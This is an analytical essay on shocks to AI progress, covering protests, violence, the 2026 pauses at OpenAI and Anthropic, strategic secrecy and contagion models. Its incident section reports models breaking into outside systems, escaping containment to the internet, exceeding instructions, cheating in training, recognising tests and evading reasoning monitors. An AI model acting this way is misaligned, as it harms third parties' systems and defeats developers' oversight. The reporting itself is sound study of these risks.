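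In March 2026, protesters marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask each company to commit to a pause if its rivals did the same. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Sanders has warned about both job losses and loss of human control. Targeting data centres makes political sense because far more people object to having a data centre nearby than belong to any group that campaigns against superintelligence. However, like a blockade, the moratorium would leave existing data centres running.

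A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026 police arrested a man suspected of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then threatening to burn down the company's headquarters. Days earlier, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that either attack delayed AI development. An attacker doesn't need majority support or the formal power to block a project, so the risk from violence could rise even while most opponents remain peaceful.

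A national ban is harder to achieve than a local one because a government that halts AI may believe it is giving up its lead over a rival, while a town that rejects a data centre gives up some tax revenue. President Trump argues that the United States could lose the AI race to China if it doesn't build data centres, and he can veto any ban the new Congress passes. As AI improves, a ban becomes more attractive to people who fear the technology, but governments also become more worried that a rival will get ahead if they stop.

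## Incidents caused by AI systems and the pauses that followed

Voters can block a data centre, but they haven't stopped anyone from training a model. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own training several times in 2026 because of what their models had done or might soon be able to do.

In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited, unauthorised internet access. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites over the summer.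 *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported no sign that the agents had revealed non-public information.

### What stopped and what continued

Most of the interrupted work was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded when it succeeds at a task. Several interruptions involved Astra, OpenAI's most advanced line of models.

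| When (2026) | Developer | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Signs of cheating in training | RL on Mythos Preview | Three days of training undone | The run, from an earlier point |
| April | Anthropic | Flawed training tasks outpacing checks | Changes to RL tasks | About a month | Repair of existing tasks |
| By 20 July | OpenAI | New kinds of failure in a long-running model | Staff access to that model | – | Work on new tests |
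| July–August | OpenAI | Hugging Face incident | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Other research, customer products |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Hugging Face incident, Astra's hacking ability | Largest planned RL run | Perhaps five weeks | Smaller-scale training |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Astra's hacking ability | Astra work below a new security standard | Weeks | Astra work that met the standard |
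| August | Anthropic | Incidents in outside tests | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | – |
| August | Anthropic | Incidents in outside tests | Higher-risk RL | Several weeks, some longer | Lower-risk RL |
| 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI | Research model's internet access | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Security testing |
| Late September | OpenAI | Model not good enough at staying within its authority | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Work on a successor |
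| By November | Anthropic | Need for tighter security | Start of training for a recent model | – | – |

Most of the details up to August come from the companies themselves, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI did not say when it first held back its largest run, so the figure of five weeks is based on an assumed start in late July.

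ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, restarting reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after fixing weaknesses that its own agents had found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had barred the models from the internet. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

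TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to the research model's escape on 20 September. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites, so it looked like a response to them.

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authority and how it told users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited nearly two months for an update. But a cancelled release doesn't stop a company's researchers from using the model or building the next one.

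The August slowdown of Astra is the clearest case of an interruption triggered by AI capability. OpenAI's written policy required stronger safeguards once a model's hacking ability might reach a "critical" level, and slower AI progress would have delayed that requirement. The Hugging Face pause is very probably another case. Weak security contributed, but less capable agents would have been much less likely to break into another company's systems.

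### Whether anyone made them stop

The companies appear to have chosen all these interruptions themselves. When OpenAI delayed Astra, it told the US government voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

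Other official responses have not forced anyone to stop training either. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported in September that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Investigations like these may still lead to penalties or new laws.

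A binding rule may come from California. OpenAI has asked the state to amend SB 53, its law on frontier AI safety, to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. The amendment would make it harder for a company to overlook an incident, though it would not necessarily require a pause.

For now, the strongest constraints on AI companies are their own policies, which they can rewrite. Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. The chance of a pause therefore depends heavily on a few executives whose companies lose money and fall behind competitors when they stop. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that it might slow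 down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Developers can pause their own work very quickly because nobody else has to approve the pause. OpenAI stopped some internal uses of its frontier models immediately after the Hugging Face incident. Even a six-month takeoff would leave developers plenty of time to pause.

### How much progress the pauses cost

A two-week stop to one kind of training does not set a whole company back by two weeks. A rough estimate is:

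time lost = length of the stop × share of progress that depended on the stopped work

During the summer pause, OpenAI continued other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune (2026). If between a quarter and all of its progress depended on the paused training, it lost half a week to two weeks of progress. The September pause was shorter but broader, because researchers also couldn't use their best models. If at least half of OpenAI's progress depended on the stopped work, it lost 0.8 to 1.6 weeks of progress during those eleven days.

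The hold on OpenAI's largest run could have added as much as three weeks to the loss, or nothing if the run wasn't ready to start, so the total is between one and seven weeks. The shares are guesses, but a loss of two or three weeks, just enough to count as a shock, seems most plausible because staff and chips could move to other useful work.

New safeguards may cause longer delays than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 percent of the inference being monitored. (Inference means running a model, including when it attempts tasks in RL.) If monitored inference takes up half the computing power of a training run, monitoring increases the computing power the run needs by 10 percent. At Davidson's growth rate, this is a delay of about a month. The delay may shrink as monitoring becomes more efficient, and monitoring could also prevent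 longer pauses later.

Outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4–15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face incident, a small direct expense for a company that by November was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Anthropic probably lost less research time in August, though its account is too vague for a similar calculation. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes Anthropic's training pause as smaller than OpenAI's. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk RL for several weeks.

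Anthropic's larger interruption may have come in the spring, before these incidents, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. Anthropic had also undone three days of training in February, but that was a routine setback rather than a shock.

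The pauses have had no visible effect on measures of AI capability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. At that rate, losing two or three weeks would lower a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, which would be hard to detect because Epoch AI's tables have differed by 0.4 points for the same model. GPT-6 Astra, released after the summer pause, scored 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That increase of nearly 16 points a year shows no slowdown, but most of Astra's development came before the pause.

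There is less evidence about the effects of the September pause. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card (the safety report published with a model) for OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the card, Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's models evidently kept improving, but we can't tell whether Astra would have been better, or ready eleven days sooner, without the pause.

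The same pause would set a company back more if it came later in a takeoff. If AI systems did nearly all the research, stopping a company from using its frontier models would stop nearly all its progress. Capability also rises fastest at the end of a path like Gan's, so each lost day would matter more to a company trying to keep its lead.

### Whether more capable systems cause more incidents

Every major AI laboratory had reported cyber incidents by mid-August, according to Axios. That does not show that AI systems had become more prone to causing them, because the number of known incidents has three parts:

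known incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share detected

In a hypothetical case where use grew fivefold and the share of incidents detected rose from 20 to 60 percent, known incidents would increase fifteenfold without any change in the models' behaviour. Both use and detection did grow. Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and has since added more sets. In July, it looked for its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI did not monitor all training and testing that involved tools until after the Hugging Face incident. It then reviewed its models' activity broadly, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

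Running the same test on different models avoids much of this problem. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built simulated tests in which a model could attack nearby security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests. The more capable Astra never did, so more capable models don't necessarily misbehave more often.

However, OpenAI designed that test itself after an incident, and it was training its new models not to repeat that incident. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. The system card quoted by thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour as severe as that in its own incidents.

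Flawed training can also make incidents more common, even if capability stays about the same. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

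The chance of an incident probably depends on how fast a company is building its models as well as how capable they are. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. During the April freeze, it flagged more than a tenth of the tasks in use for problems including rewards for cheating and broken instructions. A company that trained models more slowly would have had more time to find these faults.

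The evidence that incidents per use are rising is therefore weak. Harm per incident is much more likely to rise with capability, because a stronger model can succeed at attacks where a weaker one would fail. Pauses could then become more common even if the incident rate fell, as long as each incident frightened developers more than the last.

Jackson forecasts that incidents will persist, based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack for correcting errors. Safety devices don't solve this, because nobody can foresee every way failures will combine. AI agents leave even less slack, because they act faster than people can respond.

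Jackson mainly discusses AI in use across the economy, whereas the 2026 pauses mostly followed incidents in training and testing. The theory also applies to laboratories, but it doesn't predict how often they will stop work. Jackson also accepts that small incidents that do little damage can be part of learning to use a new technology. A developer that learns from them may need fewer pauses, even if it never eliminates accidents.

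OpenAI expects to pause again. According to Mills, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think the companies should stop training new models altogether, which would cost far more than the pauses so far. Worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so their view may not be typical. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the most powerful systems until reliable controls exist. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that the proposal did not commit the companies to stopping.

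If short pauses become routine, they will no longer be shocks. A forecaster should then include them in the expected speed of AI progress, just as they would include the computing power spent on monitoring, and use the hazard rate only for longer or unexpected stops.

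## Hiding AI progress so as not to provoke a reaction

Most of the shocks described so far begin when someone learns or guesses that AI has advanced. A laboratory or government could therefore try to avoid them by keeping its progress secret. Whether this works depends on what outsiders can still see and what they infer about the rest.

### What can stay secret, and from whom

A large data centre is hard to hide because it appears in satellite images, draws as much electricity as a small city, and needs permits, a grid connection and chips from suppliers that governments watch. Its owner can still conceal who rents it and what runs inside.

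A company can hide a model's capability simply by not releasing the model. Outsiders also can't see how much of a laboratory's research the model does, and only a few dozen people may know about a better training method. This is why Arnold doubts that spies could tell how far a rival's project has progressed.

A laboratory may want to hide its progress to keep a rival state from learning enough to justify an attack, the public from objecting, and regulators from imposing a ban. But it also wants to advertise its successes to investors and play down its setbacks. These aims conflict because a company that needs $10 billion has to tell investors something about its progress, and foreign intelligence officers can read the same prospectus.

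### What a rival infers from silence

The following numbers are invented. A rival thinks it 10 percent likely that a project is near a breakthrough. It looks for signs, such as publications or a sudden change in what the researchers work on. An open project would show them 90 percent of the time if it were near and 5 percent of the time if it weren't. A project that hides would show them 20 percent of the time if near, and still 5 percent if not. The rival knows which kind of project it is watching. By Bayes' rule, its belief after seeing nothing is:

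open: (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 1%

hiding: (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 9%

| | Open project | Project known to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival sees signs | 13.5% | 6.5% |
| Rival's belief after seeing signs | 67% | 31% |
| Rival's belief after seeing nothing | 1% | 9% |

Hiding AI progress halves the number of alarms, but it also makes the absence of an alarm much less reassuring to the rival. The rival would need about thirteen independent checks of the hidden project, all without an alarm, to be as reassured as by one such check of the open project. If the rival checked monthly, a six-month takeoff would end before it had completed them.

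Hiding a project also does not reduce false alarms, which occur 4.5 percent of the time whether the project is open or hidden. They make up a third of the alarms about the open project and more than two thirds of the alarms about the hidden one.

The effect on the chance of an attack depends on how confident the rival has to be before attacking looks worthwhile:

| Belief needed for an attack | Chance of reaching it: open | Chance of reaching it: hiding |
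|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.5% | 0% |
| 26% | 13.5% | 6.5% |
| 6% | 13.5% | 100% |

In the earlier calculation, the belief required to make war worthwhile fell from 26 percent when decisive AI was two years away to 6 percent when it was six months away. If the rival treats a breakthrough as decisive, hiding therefore protects the project early in a takeoff but endangers it later, when suspicion alone can make an attack worthwhile. A real government would have other reasons not to attack, so the last row overstates the danger, but the required belief does seem to fall as decisive AI gets closer.

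If the rival doesn't know that the project is hiding its progress, it treats silence as it would from an open project, and its belief falls to 1 percent. At the 6 percent threshold, this cuts the chance of an attack from 100 to 6.5 percent. But the rival also takes any signs it sees more seriously, and its belief then rises to 67 percent instead of 31. At the 50 percent threshold, the project would therefore be safer if the rival knew about the concealment. If the rival later discovers the concealment, it also has to reconsider every quiet month that had reassured it.

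### Lessons from secret weapons programmes

Political scientists have studied the same problem with nuclear weapons. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in weapons that would shift power in its favour. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to build the weapons secretly and reveal them only once they are finished. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

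Neither side can settle on a fixed policy in such a game. If the rival never attacked without proof, the state would build. If it always attacked, the state would gain nothing by building, and the rival would be fighting for no reason. Each side therefore chooses partly at random, and sometimes the rival attacks a state that was building nothing. According to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro call this an "accidental" preventive war and think the Iraq War is an example. The blog adds that the two states could also bargain over the weapons programme.

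When a state is known for hiding its weapons programmes, a lack of evidence does little to reassure its rivals, as the case of Iraq shows. Iraq hid its nuclear programme before the Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American intelligence analysts still concluded in 2002 that they continued. The analysts had almost no direct evidence, but they didn't expect to find any because Iraq was so good at concealment.

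*Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) compares a game with inspections to one without. It finds that doubt about whether a state has weapons can deter its enemies and produce an outcome that neither side could improve on without hurting the other, but only under limited conditions. In other circumstances, the same doubt leads to arming and conflict.

These models fit AI imperfectly, because everybody knows that the United States and China have AI programmes. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) comes closer by studying a programme that the rival knows about but whose progress is uncertain. The rival decides whether to attack based on the shift in power it expects, so it may attack when no shift was coming or hold back before a large one. In 1946 President Truman knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb. Bas and Coe argue that he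 did not use force to stop the work partly because he expected it to take a long time. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, and Truman's underestimate of their progress probably helped keep the peace.

In a later model, from Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the rival watches the programme over time and attacks when success seems imminent. Whether it attacks depends on chance, because the programme may advance before the rival notices, or the rival may mistake a stalled programme for a nearly finished one. Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage states to start programmes. One plausible reason is that a well-informed rival can wait longer before attacking, which gives the programme more time. *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, in Chicago Policy Review, warns that sabotage may also encourage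 some of the states it is meant to discourage.

With AI, governments may not be able to wait until success is imminent before responding. On a path like Gan's, the second half of the takeoff lasts about three months, so a government that needs six months to prepare a response has to act long before the final stage or not at all. Hidden progress gives it less evidence to act on. But commercial AI laboratories, unlike nuclear programmes, have customers. Selling AI reveals much of what it can do, which limits how far a laboratory's capabilities can exceed what outsiders believe them to be.

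### Why states don't simply let inspectors in

Inspections could reassure rivals who are worried by secrecy. But Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help a rival plan an attack. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam believed the United States would use what it learned to overthrow him.

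Their model gives a condition under which secret cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out a discount factor close to 1, it is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement that the cheater would lose, G is what it would gain from the new weapon compared with being caught, and k is the cost of cheating. Suppose S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2. If λ is 0.1, inspectors need a one in three chance of detecting the effort. If λ rises to 0.2 and the other values stay the same, they need a seven in eight chance. Faster AI progress would raise λ, so an agreement would need much more intrusive inspections.

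More intrusive inspections also reveal more secrets. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating is still safe for the state being monitored. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, states could always reach an agreement, however quickly one of them could build a decisive weapon. A way to verify what a data centre is doing without exposing the model inside would therefore be very valuable.

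Without such a method, AI probably stays in the "dead zone" for arms control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a further dilemma, that states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. But some limits might need no inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit air and ground forces. Limits on the largest data centres might work similarly, though limits on algorithms almost certainly wouldn't.

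Bas and Coe find that deals to stop nuclear programmes are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or nearly finished. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal. Hiding an AI project could rule out both kinds of deal, because a rival won't offer concessions to stop a breakthrough it doesn't believe is near.

A state could also hide where its AI systems are without hiding what they can do. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists concealing facilities as a way to make attacks less likely to succeed, and transparency as a way to make them less attractive. Mazarr wants the United States to do both, by dispersing and concealing parts of its AI infrastructure while promising not to attack China's and being open about its own posture. Combining the two is possible in principle, but a Chinese analyst who finds an unlisted data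 centre can't easily tell whether the United States hid it to protect it from missiles or to conceal a breakthrough.

### Promising not to use the advantage

Instead of hiding a lead, a government could try to convince its rivals that it won't use one against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might credibly commit not to threaten the survival of other countries even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The paper examines two kinds of measure, costly signals and "foreclosure guarantees".

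A costly signal of goodwill is credible only if an aggressive government would be less willing to send it than a restrained one. In an invented example, an aggressive government would gain 50 by dominating its rival, a restrained one would gain nothing by doing so, and either would gain 10 by avoiding a preventive war now. Both would pay 8 for a signal that calmed the rival, so the signal would not show which kind of government had sent it. If the government instead left a deposit of 60 with a third country, to be forfeited if it attacked, domination would be unprofitable even for an aggressive government.

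Patell and Guest identify a *power-shift problem*, in which a loss large enough to restrain a country today may be trivial once it has powerful AI. If AI raised the gain from domination to 500, the deposit of 60 would no longer deter anyone. Public promises are weak for the same reason, since other countries may be unable to punish a state that has far outgrown them. American voters may also not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

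The *type-shift problem* is that a government's intentions can change. A restrained president may lose an election, or may become more aggressive as domination gets easier. So even if a government could perfectly signal its current intentions, a rival would still be unsure how it would act later.

A foreclosure guarantee would make an attack very difficult or impossible, even if the government wanted to attack. Its AI systems might lack the necessary capabilities or reliably refuse to help, or its weapons might be able to fire only in response to aggression. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse that reliably. The restriction would also have to apply to every later system the AI helped build and to any technology it invented.

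Secrecy makes such a guarantee much harder to believe. A rival would have to verify the AI systems it knew about and check that there were no others, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States to rule out secret data centres. Patell and Guest suggest that more congressional oversight of highly classified programmes could reassure adversaries, but they warn that adversaries could also take the change as a sign that new AI weapons were coming.

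They are more hopeful when a rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use it. Restraint then only has to keep the fear of domination below the level at which war looks worthwhile. In the Bayesian example, silence from a hidden project left the rival's belief at 9 percent. If restraint measures convinced the rival that the United States was only 50 percent likely to use a breakthrough against it, the perceived danger would fall to about 4 percent, below the 6 percent threshold. Partial reassurance could therefore matter, though the threshold may fall further as the AI gets closer.

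### Internal models and what companies must disclose

Companies already use models that outsiders can't. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. It never released GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases show that there can be a long gap between training and release, but they don't show how long the gap usually is.

The same delay before release hides more progress when AI is improving faster. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month delay hides about eight points, or half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. On a path like Gan's, a delay of only three months near the end would hide half the takeoff. Companies have a reason to keep the delay short, because an unreleased model earns no revenue. That could change if a model became more valuable for doing AI research than for serving customers.

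Some laws now limit what AI developers can hide from regulators. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state can withhold these summaries from the public, so regulators may learn about a dangerous internal model before voters or foreign governments do. But near the end of a fast takeoff, a quarterly summary could arrive too late for regulators to act.

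The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches a set amount of training computation, or after they learn that it will. The Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model kept for internal research. Neither law requires a company to publish how much of its research is done by AI, though that may be the most important fact for judging how fast a takeoff is going.

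### How a leak concentrates the hazard

Suppose a steady 18-month takeoff stays secret for nine months, and then a leak reveals half of the whole rise in capability. People react as if it had all happened in one month. Under the three illustrative hazards from the earlier comparison of fast and slow takeoffs, the results are very different:

| Hazard rate per month | Chance of a shock in nine open months | Chance in the month after the leak, from the revealed jump |
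|---|---|---|
| 0.04C | 9% | No extra chance |
| 0.36v | 16% | 16% |
| 6.48v² | 16% | 80% |

If people react only to the level of AI capability, secrecy lowers the total hazard because they never react to the months they missed. If their reaction is proportional to the speed of progress, secrecy only delays it. If their reaction rises with the square of speed, a leak concentrates a modest hazard into one very dangerous month. In that case, hiding progress would make a shock less likely only if the chance of a leak was below about one in five.

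The chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret. If 500 people know it and each has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing it in any month, the chance of a leak within 18 months is 59 percent. With 50 people, it is 9 percent. If AI does most of the research, fewer people might need to know, so secrets could be easier to keep late in a takeoff, when a leak would reveal more.

### What secrecy does to each kind of shock

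Secrecy probably lowers the risk of a preventive attack early in a takeoff, when a rival would need strong evidence to act, and raises it later. A leak near the end could be especially dangerous because the rival would learn about the lead and the concealment together, with little time to check either. Secrecy should reduce sabotage more reliably, since saboteurs have to know which training run matters and where it is. But a rival that can't find the right target might attack a shared power supply instead.

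Governments impose trade restrictions mostly in response to chips and factories, which are hard to hide, so concealing a model's capability would do little to prevent them. Attempts to get around the rules can also provoke new ones, as happened with the rental rule.

If an AI company hid a strong model, investors would keep their shares in companies the model could replace until its release, then sell many at once. Hiding a setback is more dangerous for financial markets, because lenders would keep funding data centres on the assumption of rapid progress, and the companies building them would owe more when the setback became known. Secrecy would have done little to prevent the rout of November 2026, because investors were reacting largely to spending and debt that companies had disclosed.

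Hiding what a model can do won't placate people who live near a data centre. A developer can hide its identity while it negotiates for land, which may delay opposition but gives residents another grievance when they find out. But an unreleased model can't replace workers at other companies, so keeping it internal delays both those job losses and the anger they cause. A later release could then compress several years of expected job losses into a few months.

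Concealing incidents can keep the public and regulators from demanding a pause, but it doesn't remove a developer's own reasons to stop. It may also make further incidents more likely, because a company that shuts out external reviewers has fewer chances to fix faults before an agent breaks into somebody else's systems. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards because OpenAI let them look. The victim of a break-in can also disclose it without the developer's consent.

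## When one shock makes the next more likely

In December 2024, China banned gallium sales to the United States one day after the United States issued new chip rules. Without those rules, the ban would probably have come later or not at all. A forecaster who estimates the likelihood of each kind of shock separately ignores the way one shock can trigger another, and may underestimate how many will follow the first.

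A *self-exciting process* is a series of events in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further ones. Hawkes (1971), in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*, set out the standard version and suggested using it for epidemics, in which each case makes further cases more likely. For shocks to AI progress, it can take this form:

hazard rate = μ(C) + the sum of nβe^(−βs) over all past shocks

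The background rate, μ(C), is the hazard from everything except earlier shocks. Hawkes kept it constant, but here it depends on the capability index C, as in the earlier comparison of fast and slow takeoffs. Each past shock adds a term, in which s is the number of months since that shock. The *branching ratio*, n, is the average number of further shocks that one shock directly sets off. The decay rate, β, determines how quickly the effect fades, and 1/β is the average number of months between a shock and the ones it directly sets off.

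Suppose the background rate is 0.02 a month, n is 0.5 and β is 0.5, so the average wait between a shock and one it triggers is two months. A shock immediately raises the hazard from 0.02 to 0.27 a month. If no other shock occurs, the hazard falls to 0.11 after two months and 0.03 after six.

### How large a cascade gets

An outside shock is one that no earlier shock set off. It directly sets off n others on average, each of those sets off n more, and so on:

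total shocks = 1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

If each shock directly triggers an average of n more, the expected total, counting the first, is 2 shocks when n is 0.5 and 5 when n is 0.8. If n reaches 1, each generation of shocks is on average as large as the one before, so the expected total grows without limit.

Most cascades are smaller than the average. When n is 0.8, 45 percent of outside shocks trigger no further shocks, and 11 percent lead to more than ten shocks in total. A single shock that triggers no others is therefore only weak evidence that n is low.

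A short takeoff may also end before a cascade has run its course. The table shows the expected number of shocks, using the same β and a constant background of 0.02 a month:

| Branching ratio | Shocks in 6 months | Shocks in 18 months | Shocks per outside shock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.13 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 0.39 | 4.26 | No limit |

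The chance of at least one shock is the same in every row, 11 percent over six months and 30 percent over 18, because no earlier shock can set off the first one. Contagion therefore matters little for whether a takeoff will be interrupted at all, but much more for how many times an 18-month takeoff will be interrupted.

The case in the last row can occur for a while. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, points out that when n is above 1, the number of events grows exponentially but stays finite over any finite period. Epidemics begin this way and end when precautions, or a shortage of people left to infect, bring n below 1. Trade retaliation could end similarly, because a government can run out of mineral exports to ban.

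### Two kinds of shock, and truces

Shocks of one kind can also set off shocks of another. An export ban may frighten investors, and a market crash may lead a government to protect its own industry. Hawkes extended his process to cover such cases, which he called mutually exciting. With invented numbers for trade measures and market falls, the branching ratio becomes a matrix:

| Average number directly set off | By one trade measure | By one market fall |
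|---|---|---|
| Trade measures | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Market falls | 0.4 | 0.3 |

An outside trade measure sets off an average of 0.7 further shocks in the first generation, 0.41 in the second and 0.24 in the third. The ratio of each generation to the one before it approaches the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is 0.3 + √(0.2 × 0.4), or 0.58. Because this is below 1, cascades die out. In total, one outside trade measure leads to an average of 1.71 trade measures (including itself) and 0.98 market falls.

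Someone who studied trade and markets separately would see two branching ratios of 0.3 and predict only 1.43 shocks in each case. But many of the follow-on shocks come from the links between trade and markets. If both cross effects rose to 0.7, the largest eigenvalue would reach 1, even though each kind of shock would still look harmless on its own.

The same formula can include a truce as an event with a negative contribution. Suppose the hazard of a new trade measure is 0.2 a month, and a truce lowers it by 0.1 at first, with the effect fading over an average of six months. After six months, the hazard is back up to 0.16. The truce directly prevents 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 measures. It also prevents the measures that those would have set off, which brings the total to 1.2 if n is 0.5. A truce with a fixed term, like the one agreed in Busan, is better represented by a constant reduction that ends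 on the day the truce expires.

Negative terms can push the hazard below zero, which makes no sense. Hawkes thought such models could still be useful approximations if this was unlikely. Multiplying the hazard by a fraction instead of subtracting from it avoids the problem. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) does this for cyberattacks. Once defenders respond, one fraction reduces the background and another reduces the remaining effect of past attacks. If a truce halved a background of 0.1 a month and cut an excitation of 0.3 to a fifth, the hazard would drop from 0.4 to 0.11. The cyber model also assumes that no new software weaknesses trigger attacks during the response. A similar assumption would not be justified for a truce over AI, because the laboratories could keep making progress.

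### Where researchers have used these models

The financial evidence is the most detailed. *Modeling Financial Contagion Using Mutually Exciting Jump Processes* (Aït-Sahalia, Cacho-Diaz and Laeven, 2010 working paper; final version in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, 2015) fitted a model to daily share indices from six regions, with most of the data running from 1980 to 2008. The model paired the United States with each of the other regions in turn, and a sudden jump in either market could raise the chance of jumps in both.

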